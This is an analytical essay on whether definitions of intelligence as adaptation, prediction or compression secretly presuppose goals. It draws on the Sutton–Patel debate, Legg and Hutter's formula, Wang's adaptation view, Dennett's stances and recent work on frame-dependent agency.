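# Do Definitions of Intelligence as Adaptation, Prediction or Compression Presuppose Goals?

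## What are goal-free definitions of intelligence, and what is the objection to them?

The best-known definitions of intelligence in AI research describe it as an ability to achieve goals. Goal-free definitions leave out goals, objectives and rewards, and describe intelligence as adaptation to an environment, as prediction of what comes next, or as compression, which means rewriting data in fewer bits. Critics object that nobody can call one system more intelligent than another without some measure of doing well, and that such a measure is itself a goal.

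In a September 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel and the computer scientist Richard Sutton disagreed about whether large language models have goals. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. He treats having a goal as the essence of intelligence, and told Patel that without goals "you're just a behaving system". A large language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Sutton expected Patel to grant that such a model has no goal, but Patel answered that it has one: "Next token prediction."

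Sutton said that next-token prediction is not a goal because it "doesn't change the world". The model's predictions have no influence on which tokens arrive. Patel conceded that the goal was not about the external world. Sutton still would not call it a goal, or at least "not a substantive goal", because nobody can say a system has a goal if it is "just sitting there predicting" and enjoying its own accuracy.

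Patel used "goal" to mean the score a model gets in training, where every guess has a right answer, while Sutton used it to mean an outcome that a system brings about by acting. Sutton's own remarks show how close the two ideas are. Earlier in the interview he had complained that a language model has no goal and therefore no right thing to say. Yet he also allowed that a system that forecasts events in the world does have "ground truth", since it makes a forecast and then sees what happens. So on his view a prediction can be right or wrong without any reward.

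Patel later argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token and the model is rewarded in proportion to how well it predicted the true token. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but it does not answer Sutton's objection, because an action in ordinary reinforcement learning affects what happens next, while a guess about a fixed text does not change the text. Patel also says that developers first make a base model that does "pure imitation learning" and then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent "with goals and self-awareness". If the goals come from the second stage, next-token prediction was not a goal in that sense.

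Sutton does not seem to have changed his mind since. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, he again called having a goal a "central part of intelligence". He did not return to next-token prediction, and his main complaint about language models was that their weights stop changing once the models are in use. He estimated that the fluent use of language makes up "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". This need not conflict with his earlier remark that a thing without goals is not intelligent, because he did not say that a system without goals could have that share.

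In the 2026 conversation, the interviewer Sonya Huang asked whether her loss curve, the record of a model's prediction error during training, doesn't already show which of two datasets made the model better. Javed said "Right", but answered that a human still has to decide which data to generate. Neither disputed that the curve ranks models, but Javed doubted that a ranking removes the need for someone to choose.

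### Definitions that mention goals

Sutton took his definition from John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". McCarthy specified the "computational part" to exclude other things that help people achieve goals, such as strength and wealth.

The most worked-out definition of this kind comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

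Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over all environments that a computer could simulate and in which total reward is bounded. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones. An agent scores highly if it does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complicated ones.

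Goals enter the formula through V. Legg and Hutter wanted to be able to set an agent different goals. One can explain a goal to a person in words, but this fails even with dogs and cats, so they borrowed animal psychologists' method of shaping behaviour with food. Each environment gives the agent a reward, and the agent's goal is to get as much of it as possible.

### Definitions that leave goals out

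Few definitions of intelligence from outside AI mention goals. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some seventy definitions. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen by AI researchers, in two of the thirty-five by psychologists, and in none of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts. Most of the writers who left goals out probably did not do so deliberately. They wrote about learning, reasoning or adjusting to new situations and did not ask what these abilities were for. A few, though, had definite reasons for defining intelligence without goals.

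Adaptation is the oldest of these ideas, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has used it most systematically in AI. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this definition, an intelligent system uses experience to adjust to its environment, but never has all the information, time or memory it would need to get everything right.

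Wang wanted a definition that could guide a research programme. He judged candidates by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set for defining probability: a definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. To be close to ordinary usage, a definition of intelligence has to fit normal human beings. It cannot rest on anything peculiar to humans, because that would rule out animal and alien intelligence by definition. It should also exclude a program that sorts lists, which most people do not call intelligent however useful it is. Adaptation meets these conditions rather well. It excludes a conventional sorting program, for example, because the program handles its millionth list exactly as it handled its first.

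Avoiding goals was not Wang's main purpose, however, and he does not always avoid them. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* he calls intelligence an "experience-driven form of adaptation" and, in the same sentence, the ability of a system "to achieve its goals" with insufficient knowledge and resources. Whether adaptation in his sense always has a goal therefore depends on the details of his theory. Legg and Hutter objected to the clause about resources in his definition, which they called "either superfluous, or wrong", and not to the missing goal. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argued, nobody would rank it above the human because its brain was smaller.

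In a less famous definition from Legg and Hutter's collection, the need for criteria is more explicit. In 1999 the AI researcher H. Nakashima defined intelligence as the ability to process information properly in a complex environment. Nakashima added that the criteria of properness "are not predefined" and that the system acquires them as it processes information.

The best-known statement of the prediction view is *On Intelligence* (2004), by Jeff Hawkins with Sandra Blakeslee. Hawkins argues that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores patterns and constantly uses them to predict what we will sense next. He defines intelligence as the capacity to remember and predict patterns in the world, including those in language, mathematics and social life.

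Hawkins mainly wanted to avoid defining intelligence by behaviour. Since Alan Turing, AI researchers had tended to judge a machine by what it does, and Hawkins thought they had overlooked understanding as a result. Someone who lies still in the dark and thinks is intelligent at that moment, though she is achieving nothing visible. The prediction view also appealed to him because it let him imagine intelligent machines with a working equivalent of the neocortex but without the hunger, fear or ambition that he attributed to older parts of the brain.

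Legg and Hutter partly agree with him. They allow that an agent with no objective to apply its intelligence to could "perhaps" be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set such intelligence aside because it would be "unobservable" and "of no practical consequence". This may be a good enough answer to the silent thinker, but it is a poor one for a machine that pursues no goals yet prints its forecasts, because anybody can check forecasts against events and many people would pay for good ones.

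People who want a numerical measure of intelligence have chosen compression. Hutter funds a contest, the Hutter Prize, for compressing a one-gigabyte file of Wikipedia text. Its *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page lists a nominal prize of 500,000 euros, and an entrant who beats the record by some percentage receives that percentage of the money. Hutter's stated motive is that "compression ratios can be regarded as intelligence measures".

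Hutter uses a string of a thousand digits beginning 14159 to explain why compression and prediction go together. Someone who sees only noise cannot shorten the string or predict the next digit. Someone who recognises the decimals of π can replace the string with a short program that also produces digit 1,001. Hutter adds that a system that predicts its environment well has what it most needs to act well.

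Matt Mahoney, who maintains a related benchmark, had already proposed the compression ratio as an "objective and quantitative alternative test for AI" in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). He wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Turing test is expensive to run, and its result depends on which people take part. Testing compression only requires running the program and checking the size of the file, and *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, also by Mahoney, describes it as "quick, quantitative, objective, and repeatable".

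Neither Hutter nor Mahoney offers compression as a replacement for goals. On the contest page, Hutter informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and he names "compression and utility maximization" as the key concepts of a formal definition. Mahoney bases the link between compression and intelligence on a theorem Hutter proved in 2000. Roughly, the theorem shows that to maximize its reward in an unknown environment, an agent should assume that the environment runs on the shortest program consistent with its observations. Mahoney says the proof covers "any goal-seeking agent". He also distinguishes solving the benchmark from building a model "useful for a particular purpose".

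Hutter and Mahoney mention goals when they explain why anyone should care about the compression score, but the score itself doesn't involve goals. A person who had never heard of agents or rewards could rank every entry in the contest correctly by counting bytes. The explanations do show that the two leading advocates of compression think of it as an ingredient of goal-directed intelligence. Legg and Hutter doubted in 2007 that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. Elsewhere in the same paper, they criticized tests in which the subject only receives questions and cannot influence what comes next, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Sutton made much the same objection to Patel eighteen years later.

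### The objection

Legg and Hutter state the objection in passing, while explaining how they derived one definition from ten. They observe that an individual's intelligence is related to the ability to succeed or to "profit", and they think either idea "implies the existence of some kind of objective or goal". They add that the definitions don't specify the goal, and that it may differ between individuals.

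Of the ten definitions, only the psychologist Robert Sternberg's uses the word "goals". The others have phrases like W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience", or R. Pinter's ability to adapt "adequately" to new situations. One can fairly ask Dearborn what would count as profit and Pinter what the adaptation has to be adequate for, and in practice both would presumably have pointed to doing well in life. But Legg and Hutter assert, without arguing for it, that every answer to such a question names a goal. They rely on this assertion to move from definitions that mostly don't mention goals to one centred on them.

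The argument doesn't depend on the psychologists. If intelligence comes in degrees, as Wang thinks, then a definition must provide a standard of success, meaning some way of telling which of two systems is more intelligent. Wang requires a good definition to give guidance on how to determine the degree. For adaptation, the standard is presumably survival or some other measure of fit between a system and its surroundings. For prediction, it is a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and outcome, and the better predictor has the smaller total penalty. For compression, it is description length, the number of bits needed to write the data in a given code or programming language.

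Each definition uses a function s that assigns a number to a system, and counts system A as more intelligent than system B when s(A) is greater than s(B). For Legg and Hutter, s is Υ, which adds up rewards. For the Hutter Prize, s is the negative of the compressed archive's size. There is no mathematical reason to call one of these functions a goal and not the other. The critic therefore concludes that Hawkins and Mahoney have goals in their definitions just as McCarthy does. Hawkins and Mahoney each chose a particular goal (predicting accurately and writing briefly, respectively), while McCarthy left the choice open.

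The critic can add that the choice of measure affects which organisms count as most intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. A supporter of the adaptation view who wants people to rank above bacteria has to choose another measure of fit, and the word "adaptation" does not determine which.

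The first half of this argument seems right, since a ranking needs something to rank by, but the step from a standard of success to a goal is doubtful. Sailors can, for example, rank two printed tide tables for the same harbour by average error, so there is a standard of success. The tables also have a function, because somebody made them to forecast the tides. But they have no goal of their own, meaning an outcome that a system itself steers toward when circumstances change. If the harbour silted up, the tables would stay the same. Patel's answer to Sutton establishes that a language model in training has a standard of success and a function, but Sutton was denying that it has a goal of its own. "Presupposes a goal" can refer to a standard of success, a function or a goal of the system's own, and the objection is much more plausible for some of these than for others.

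The ambiguity also matters for the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis holds that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal however intelligent it is, where a final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. If intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals a system has, the definition leaves the final goal open and the thesis could be true. But if every workable measure of intelligence contains a particular goal, and a system must itself hold that goal to score well, then a very intelligent system could not have just any final goal, and the thesis would be false or need to be narrower.

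## Is a standard of success the same thing as a goal?

Written out as premises, the objection to goal-free definitions looks like this:

1. Intelligence comes in degrees.
2. If it comes in degrees, a definition has to settle, at least for many pairs of systems, which has more of it.
3. Nobody can settle that without a standard of success.
4. A standard of success is a goal.

It follows that every definition of intelligence has a goal in it, whether or not its author used the word.

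Treating intelligence as all or nothing would not stop the argument at the start, because a definition would then need a test that separates intelligent systems from the rest, and the critic could ask what the systems that pass have succeeded at. Nor does the critic need a complete ranking. Even if a superb forecaster who cannot cope with a new job is neither more nor less intelligent than a mediocre forecaster who copes with anything, the critic needs only one pair of systems that can be compared to ask what the comparison is based on.

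If "standard of success" just means whatever one ranks by, then every ranking needs one by definition. The word "success" does suggest something more, since we can rank stones by mass but nobody calls the heavier stone more successful. A critic could therefore say that success already implies an aim, which would make the last premise trivially true. But then comparing two systems might need only a measure, not a standard of success. Either way, the critic still has to justify the disputed step from "A scores higher than B" to "there is a goal here".

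### Whose goal?

A goal always belongs to someone or something, but the last premise doesn't specify whose. As with the tide tables, the goal could be the assessor's standard, the system's function, or the system's own goal. Four cases show how much these three can differ.

A thermometer, much like a tide table, can be judged by a standard of success without having a goal. Its function is to show the temperature, and a meteorologist can rank thermometers by average error, but if the printed scale slips, the mercury does nothing to compensate. The standard people use to judge a thing can also differ from its function. An antique dealer, for example, may rank the same thermometers by age and workmanship. People can even apply a standard to something that has no function of that kind. Climatologists infer past temperatures from tree rings and can rank trees by how closely their rings track temperature,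 although nobody designed trees to keep records.

A standard of accuracy does not by itself give a thermometer a goal. Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, complained that AI systems relied on people to keep their knowledge correct, and argued that the systems should do this themselves. In another essay of the same month, he imagined a machine that recognises chairs. If it can also try to sit down and measure its success at sitting, it can improve its recogniser without anyone's help. Similarly, a thermometer could dip itself in melting ice every morning and reset its scale. The meteorologist's standard would be the same as before, but the thermometer would now be acting on it, and one could reasonably say that it steers toward its own accuracy.

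A thermostat does steer toward an outcome. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer and the room returns to the set temperature. All three candidates usually coincide here, because the occupant judges the thermostat by how well it holds the temperature, the manufacturer built it to do that, and the device itself works toward that outcome. This makes the example misleading, since the three can look like one thing. If the manufacturer misprinted the dial, the thermostat might hold the room at 17 degrees when the occupant sets it to 20. It would then steer reliably toward an outcome that neither the manufacturer nor the occupant wants, and do badly by the occupant's standard. Tugby (2024), in a book on purposes in nature, allows that thermostats are "arguably" goal-directed, and he gives functions and goals separate chapters.

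Suppose a child is good at matrix puzzles, which ask for the missing piece in a grid of patterns. She works through a page of them because a teacher gave it to her, gets nearly all of them right, and never thinks about them again. The psychologist's standard is the number of correct answers. Nobody designed the child to solve matrices, though natural selection may have shaped the abilities she uses. She wants to go to lunch, but her result is still good evidence of her intelligence.

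The critic can answer that the child had the goal of finding the missing pieces, because otherwise she would have drawn a rabbit on the sheet. I think the critic is right that her answers are good evidence of her intelligence only if she is trying, which is why testers worry about bored children. But she is no less intelligent on a day when she draws the rabbit, and the psychologist's standard is still the number of correct answers.

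Legg and Hutter's formula includes goals but does not separate ability from willingness. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent actually collects, so a child who could solve every puzzle but does not care about the reward gets a low score. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a related confusion in measures of whether a system has a goal, which can fail to distinguish aiming at something from being able to reach it. They describe a remedy from Everitt and colleagues: estimate what a system can do in controlled conditions, compute the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and then see how much of its ability the system uses on the task. This remedy makes sense only if an assessor can measure the ability separately from the goal it is applied to.

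The last case is a butler who is very good at running someone else's household. The standard is how well he meets his employer's ends, and meeting them is his function as an employee. Unlike the child, he pursues what the assessor measures. If the fish doesn't arrive, he finds another dish, and if his employer changes the guest list, he changes the seating. So the dinner is his own goal in the sense that he steers toward it, but it is not a final goal, because he pursues it for his wages. The butler is intelligent by McCarthy's definition, regardless of where his goals came from. Reinforcement learning also leaves the source of the goal open. In a list of principles on his website, Sutton proposes that all goals can be thought of as maximizing a number that the agent receives from outside. Someone else may therefore decide what counts as doing well, as in the butler's household.

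The thermometer and the child each meet a standard without having a matching goal, and the misprinted thermostat steers toward an outcome without meeting the standard. So a standard of success is not the same as the system's own goal, if there is a fact about which systems have goals of their own. Sutton denies that there is such a fact, at least about the system alone.

### Dennett's stances and Sutton's observers

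In his 2016 essay *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton endorses McCarthy's definition and argues that having a goal is a matter of the relationship between a system and an observer, not really a property of the system itself. He took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who set it out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it over the following decades.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance is to assume that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if someone pumps the clock full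 of liquid helium, the physical stance is needed again. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what furthers its goals. This works for people nearly all the time and for most mammals most of the time. It also works for a chess computer, which will not take your knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

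Dennett claims that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. He raises the obvious worry that everything would then have beliefs and desires, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replies that the strategy adds no predictive power in this case, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

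Sutton turns this into a definition. He writes that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms." A thermostat therefore has a goal for a homeowner, who can best understand it as keeping the temperature constant, but not for a repairman, who has to understand its mechanism. Similarly, a weak player does best to think of a chess computer as trying to checkmate him, while its programmer may do better to think about the code. Sutton published the same definition in a 2020 journal article, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

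Sutton's version counts a thermometer as having a goal. Hardly anyone who owns a digital thermometer knows how its sensor works, but everyone understands it by its outcome, a reading that matches the temperature, so on Sutton's version it has a goal for nearly everyone. Dennett can say that the design stance is enough here, since we predict the reading from what the manufacturer built the device to do, and attributing desires to it adds nothing. His distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance corresponds fairly well to the distinction between a function and a goal of the system's own, which Sutton's contrast between outcomes and mechanisms doesn't capture.

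Sutton and Patel disagree about whether next-token prediction is a goal, but Patel seems entitled to call it one under Sutton's 2016 definition. A person who wants to know what a language model will do in training can predict that much better from "it gives a high probability to whatever text tends to come next" than from billions of weights. Sutton could answer that by "outcome" he meant a change in the world, which is what he told Patel, but his short definition doesn't include that restriction and drops McCarthy's words "in the world". The definition is too loose to rule out that a trained predictor acquires aims, though this doesn't show that it does.

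The second problem is that on Sutton's account a system can lose its goals when somebody learns how it works. Dennett thought this would be intolerable. He asks us to imagine Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything that happens on Wall Street by tracking particles. They watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But if they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett concludes that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

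Sutton once had a more objective account, which he illustrated in another 2001 essay with an example from the psychologist William James. An air bubble that rises through water into an upturned jar stays there, while a frog in the same jar keeps trying until it finds a way around. Sutton called this varying of means toward fixed ends the heart of purposiveness. The account is more objective because whether the frog varies its means does not depend on the observer.

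In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tries to make this idea exact. He asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its goals when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, but that makes the goal depend on our ignorance. Bennett prefers an answer he calls the unity condition, which allows us to explain behaviour by a goal only when the goal brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, a rule connecting that stimulus to that movement covers all the facts without mentioning food. Another animal might respond to many different stimuli with many different movements, and the only description that fits all the episodes might be that it does whatever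 is likely to bring it food. Then the aim of getting food is a real part of the explanation. Bennett adds that the account must leave room for mistakes, so the situations only have to resemble ones in which the animal could get food.

A thermostat fails this test, because the same bend in the same strip of metal closes the switch every time. So whether it has a goal of its own depends on whether having a goal requires steering or Bennett's unity. Dennett would call it a matter of degree. He points out that the same control mechanism could be connected to a water tank or a train and regulate something else, so there is little reason to say that it is concerned with the warmth of this room. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would become harder to put to another use and more natural to describe as wanting the room warm.

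Some researchers set stricter conditions than these. *Active Inference* (2026) describes agency as the capacity for actions that are based on mental states such as beliefs and desires, aim at outcomes that realize those states, and are causally explained by them. These accounts differ on whether the thermostat has goals, and some would differ on the frog. Only Sutton's 2016 definition counts the thermometer as having goals.

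### Does having a goal depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), make the most general challenge to a sharp line between a standard of success and a goal. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that we can judge whether a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices that the system does not dictate.

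They begin with four conditions that philosophers had proposed for agency, and argue that each involves such a choice. An agent must be an individual, so an observer has to draw a boundary around it. When a person feels her way with a stick, the boundary can include the stick or leave it out. An agent must be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Whether a formal causal model contains such a source depends on which variables the modeller included. An agent must also adapt, which depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that assigns an output to every input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does. If any change of output counts, defining intelligence as adaptation would also cover a sorting program, because its output changes with the list it is given.

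The remaining condition is that the agent has a goal, and here the argument has some mathematics behind it. Suppose that we watch a system's choices and try to infer what reward it is maximizing. Write V(π) for the expected total reward of a way of behaving π:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

If the reward is zero in every situation, then V(π) = 0 for every π, so whatever the system does is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits every possible system, and behaviour alone can never establish that a system has one particular goal. Less trivial rewards raise the same difficulty. In examples from Abel and colleagues, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations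 or Dennett's test of usefulness.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by examining a more specific proposal. MacDermott and colleagues defined a system as goal-directed toward something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimizes for that thing. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, and a mouse that wanders at random scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so that random and optimal behaviour look the same. They also ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure.

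This conclusion seems too strong, because the fit can be objective. Once the modeller has fixed the model, how well it predicts the mouse is a matter of fact. Dennett made the same point about stances. Abel and colleagues also overstate when they call the choice of principle arbitrary. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but some may still be better than others. Dennett, for example, had a reason for excluding the lectern. Abel and colleagues also admit that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. In physics, velocity depends on the frame of reference, but there are exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another. Without similar rules for agency, the claim that it is frame-dependent may mean little more than that "agent" is a vague word.

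Even if they are right, I think a standard and a goal are still different things. In the most permissive frame, any behaviour that fits a goal shows that the system has it. The broken thermostat then has the goal of 20 degrees and achieves it perfectly, but an occupant who set it to 16 rates it as useless, so her standard differs from its goal. Every rock has goals in this frame too, so it would be no criticism of Hawkins or Mahoney that the systems they rank also have them. In a stricter frame, which requires varied means or predictive gain, the frog has a goal and the thermometer has none. The choice of frame affects which things have goals, and perhaps which goals they have, but a system doesn't acquire a goal in any frame merely because somebody ranked it.

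Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency. If it doesn't, as someone who defines intelligence as prediction may well believe, their argument about agency does not apply to intelligence.

### What each side can still say

The case against the last premise, that a standard of success is a goal, is strongest when two assessors want opposite things. A meteorologist ranks thermometers by how accurate they are, and the owner of a joke shop ranks them by how wrong they are. If a standard gave a goal to the thing measured, the same thermometer would have the goals of being both accurate and inaccurate, and would have gained the second when the shop opened, which is absurd. Similarly, a nurse who measures a child's height doesn't give the child the goal of being tall.

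The critic's best reply is that intelligence, unlike height, is an ability. On one common analysis, saying that a girl can solve a puzzle means that she would solve it if she tried, and trying involves a goal. This is a fair point about people, but the goal is only hypothetical, and she need never have it. The abilities of things that don't try don't involve even a hypothetical goal. Saying that a good thermometer can show the temperature to a tenth of a degree means only that it reliably does so under normal conditions. A definition of intelligence as prediction or compression can use "ability" in this sense.

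The critic has a stronger case when asking why one ranking and not another should count as a measure of intelligence. Suppose someone ranks systems by the share of vowels in their output, or by the accuracy of the forecasts they make on Tuesdays. Each ranking is as precise as any that Hutter or Mahoney uses. Neither measures intelligence, and a natural explanation is that nobody has any reason to care about them, whereas accurate forecasting in general helps with almost anything a person might want to do. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) generalizes this explanation with the hypothesis that perception, language, knowledge and the other abilities we associate with intelligence can all be understood as serving to maximize reward. On this view, we should value accurate prediction as part of intelligence because it increases reward, and a kind of accuracy that never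 did so would not be part of intelligence.

Defenders of the goal-free definitions don't have to accept this explanation. They could reply, without mentioning a goal, that vowels have nothing to do with how well a system represents the world and that singling out Tuesdays is arbitrary. But someone with no aims might not find Tuesdays any more arbitrary than the whole week, so I grant the critic that goals probably have something to do with why people care about these measures.

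That is a much weaker claim than the last premise, and it requires nothing of the system being measured. Goals often explain why a scale exists without being part of what it measures. Mineralogists rank minerals by which scratches which, and people find the scale useful because they cut stone and make tools, but quartz scratches calcite whatever anyone wants to build. The comparison is limited because scratching gives a single order, while different loss functions, or different codes for writing data, can rank systems differently. If people's aims decide which loss function or code to use, and a different choice would change which systems rank highest, then goals are part of the measure itself and not only the reason for having one. How far this happens depends on the details of each definition.

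## Must adaptation be adaptation toward something?

A car left out in the rain rusts in response to its surroundings, but nobody says it is adapting. Anyone who defines intelligence as adaptation has to explain the difference. The obvious answer is that adaptation makes a system better at something, and the critic will then ask what that something is.

### Attempts and consequences

Wang's definition of intelligence includes working with insufficient knowledge and resources, which he divides into three conditions. The system is finite, so its speed and memory stay roughly constant. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer may lose its value if it comes late. It is open, so it can be given any task it can read. A doctor in an emergency department meets all three conditions, but a program that has a correct method for every valid input, and enough time to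 run it, does not.

Wang contrasts intelligence with "a constant and invariant ability", such as animal instinct or ordinary computation. In a stable environment instinct is often better, because a fixed routine is simpler and more efficient. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither routine nor learning helps. Intelligence has the advantage only where the environment changes, but not too fast.

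Wang adds that adaptation in his sense is "the attempt, not the consequence". A system adjusts to its past experience, but this improves its performance only if the future resembles the past, which is not guaranteed. Wang calls the adjustment adaptive even if it makes things worse, because he judges it by the experience the system had when it adjusted.

Suppose a bird has visited two garden feeders ten times each, and found seed in the left one eight times and in the right one three times. It starts going to the left feeder. Overnight the owner swaps them, and the bird does worse than if it had learned nothing. The bird adapted by Wang's test, which seems right, since it could not have known about the swap.

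But an attempt has to be an attempt at something. If the bird had started going to the right after the same twenty visits, that change would have depended just as systematically on its past experience. It would look foolish because the bird needs seed. If the bird mainly needed to avoid squirrels, and squirrels gathered wherever the seed was, going right would have been the sensible adjustment. When we judge the bird by its past experience, we don't fault it for bad luck, but we still need a way to decide which outcomes count as good.

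In *Intelligence as adaptation*, a section of his online book, Wang writes that an adaptive system changes in the direction of improving its "problem-solving (that is, goal-achieving) ability". Changes may come from experience or occur at random, but only the "good changes", those that help the system achieve its goals, survive. This seems to conflict with his remark about attempts, since a change that survives because it helped has been selected for its consequences. The two can be reconciled if the system keeps whatever has worked so far on the assumption that it will keep working. On either reading, the system has goals.

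One part of adaptation, learning from experience, may not require goals. In NARS, the reasoning system that Wang designed around his definition, the truth-value of a statement measures how much the system's experience supports it. The bird's estimates of eight in ten and three in ten fit its experience regardless of what the bird wants. So learning from experience can be judged by how well it fits the evidence, and that standard is not one of the learner's goals.

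It is hard to leave goals out of Wang's definition of intelligence because it includes a clause about insufficient resources, which he added to separate intelligence from computation. He describes adaptation as using the past to predict the future and also as using bounded resources to meet unbounded demands. A bird could keep an accurate tally of the colours of passing cars, but whether this would waste its limited attention depends on what it needs. Wang's system, NARS, likewise has to divide its time among tasks by assigning them priorities.

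Wang doesn't say which goals, however. The system has to be open to tasks of any content, and in NARS most goals come from the system's experience and can be revised. In this respect his definition is closer to McCarthy's than the word "adaptation" suggests.

### Intelligence as a slope

Wang also proposes a measure of intelligence. He identifies intelligence with S′(t), the rate at which a system's ability to solve problems, S(t), changes over time. An ordinary program has S′(t) = 0 because it handles the same input the same way each time. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so its S′(t) is positive at first and falls toward zero. He thinks a system like NARS keeps learning at a roughly constant rate.

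Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the original intelligence quotient was a slope of this kind. Testers divided a child's mental age by her actual age, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 could do what a typical twelve-year-old could. Children start from much the same point, so those who know more at ten have mostly learned faster. We can't infer this about computers, because a programmer can build a high level of skill into a system that learns nothing.

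But a slope depends on consequences. After the owner swaps the feeders, the bird's success at finding seed falls, so S′(t) is negative over that period, even though the bird was adapting all along by Wang's other test. Wang could reasonably reply that one should measure the slope only where the environment is fairly stable. Even then, S has to be the ability to do something in particular.

Suppose that over a year learner A gains 40 points on a chess test and 10 on a navigation test, while learner B gains 10 on the chess test and 40 on the navigation test. To calculate a single rate of improvement for each learner, a tester has to decide how much weight to give each test.

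| | Chess gain | Navigation gain | Total, chess 0.7 and navigation 0.3 | Total, chess 0.3 and navigation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 40 | 10 | 31 | 19 |
| Learner B | 10 | 40 | 19 | 31 |

A is the better learner under the first pair of weights, and B is better under the second. More generally, if w is the weight on chess and 1 − w the weight on navigation, A is better exactly when 40w + 10(1 − w) > 10w + 40(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 1/2. No fact about the learners determines what w should be.

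Wang accepts that the choice of test problems inevitably biases the result. He expects versions of NARS to form only a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked. When one version is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, he says the two have different "personalities" and roughly the same level of intelligence.

Calling A and B equally intelligent causes a difficulty. Suppose a learner C gains 45 at chess and 15 at navigation. C beats A by 5 points whatever the weights, so if A and B were equally intelligent, C should also beat B. But with the weight of 0.3 on chess, C scores 24 and B scores 31. It is safer to say that A and B cannot be compared. C is still more intelligent than A on any weighting of these two tests. That result is goal-neutral within the limits of the two tests, but this approach leaves most pairs of learners without a ranking.

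Even with a single test, the ranking can depend on the scale. If one learner goes from 10 points to 20 while another goes from 100 to 120, the second has gained more points, but the first has gained more relative to its starting score. The old quotient avoided this problem by measuring ability in years of normal childhood development, but a chess program has no equivalent norm.

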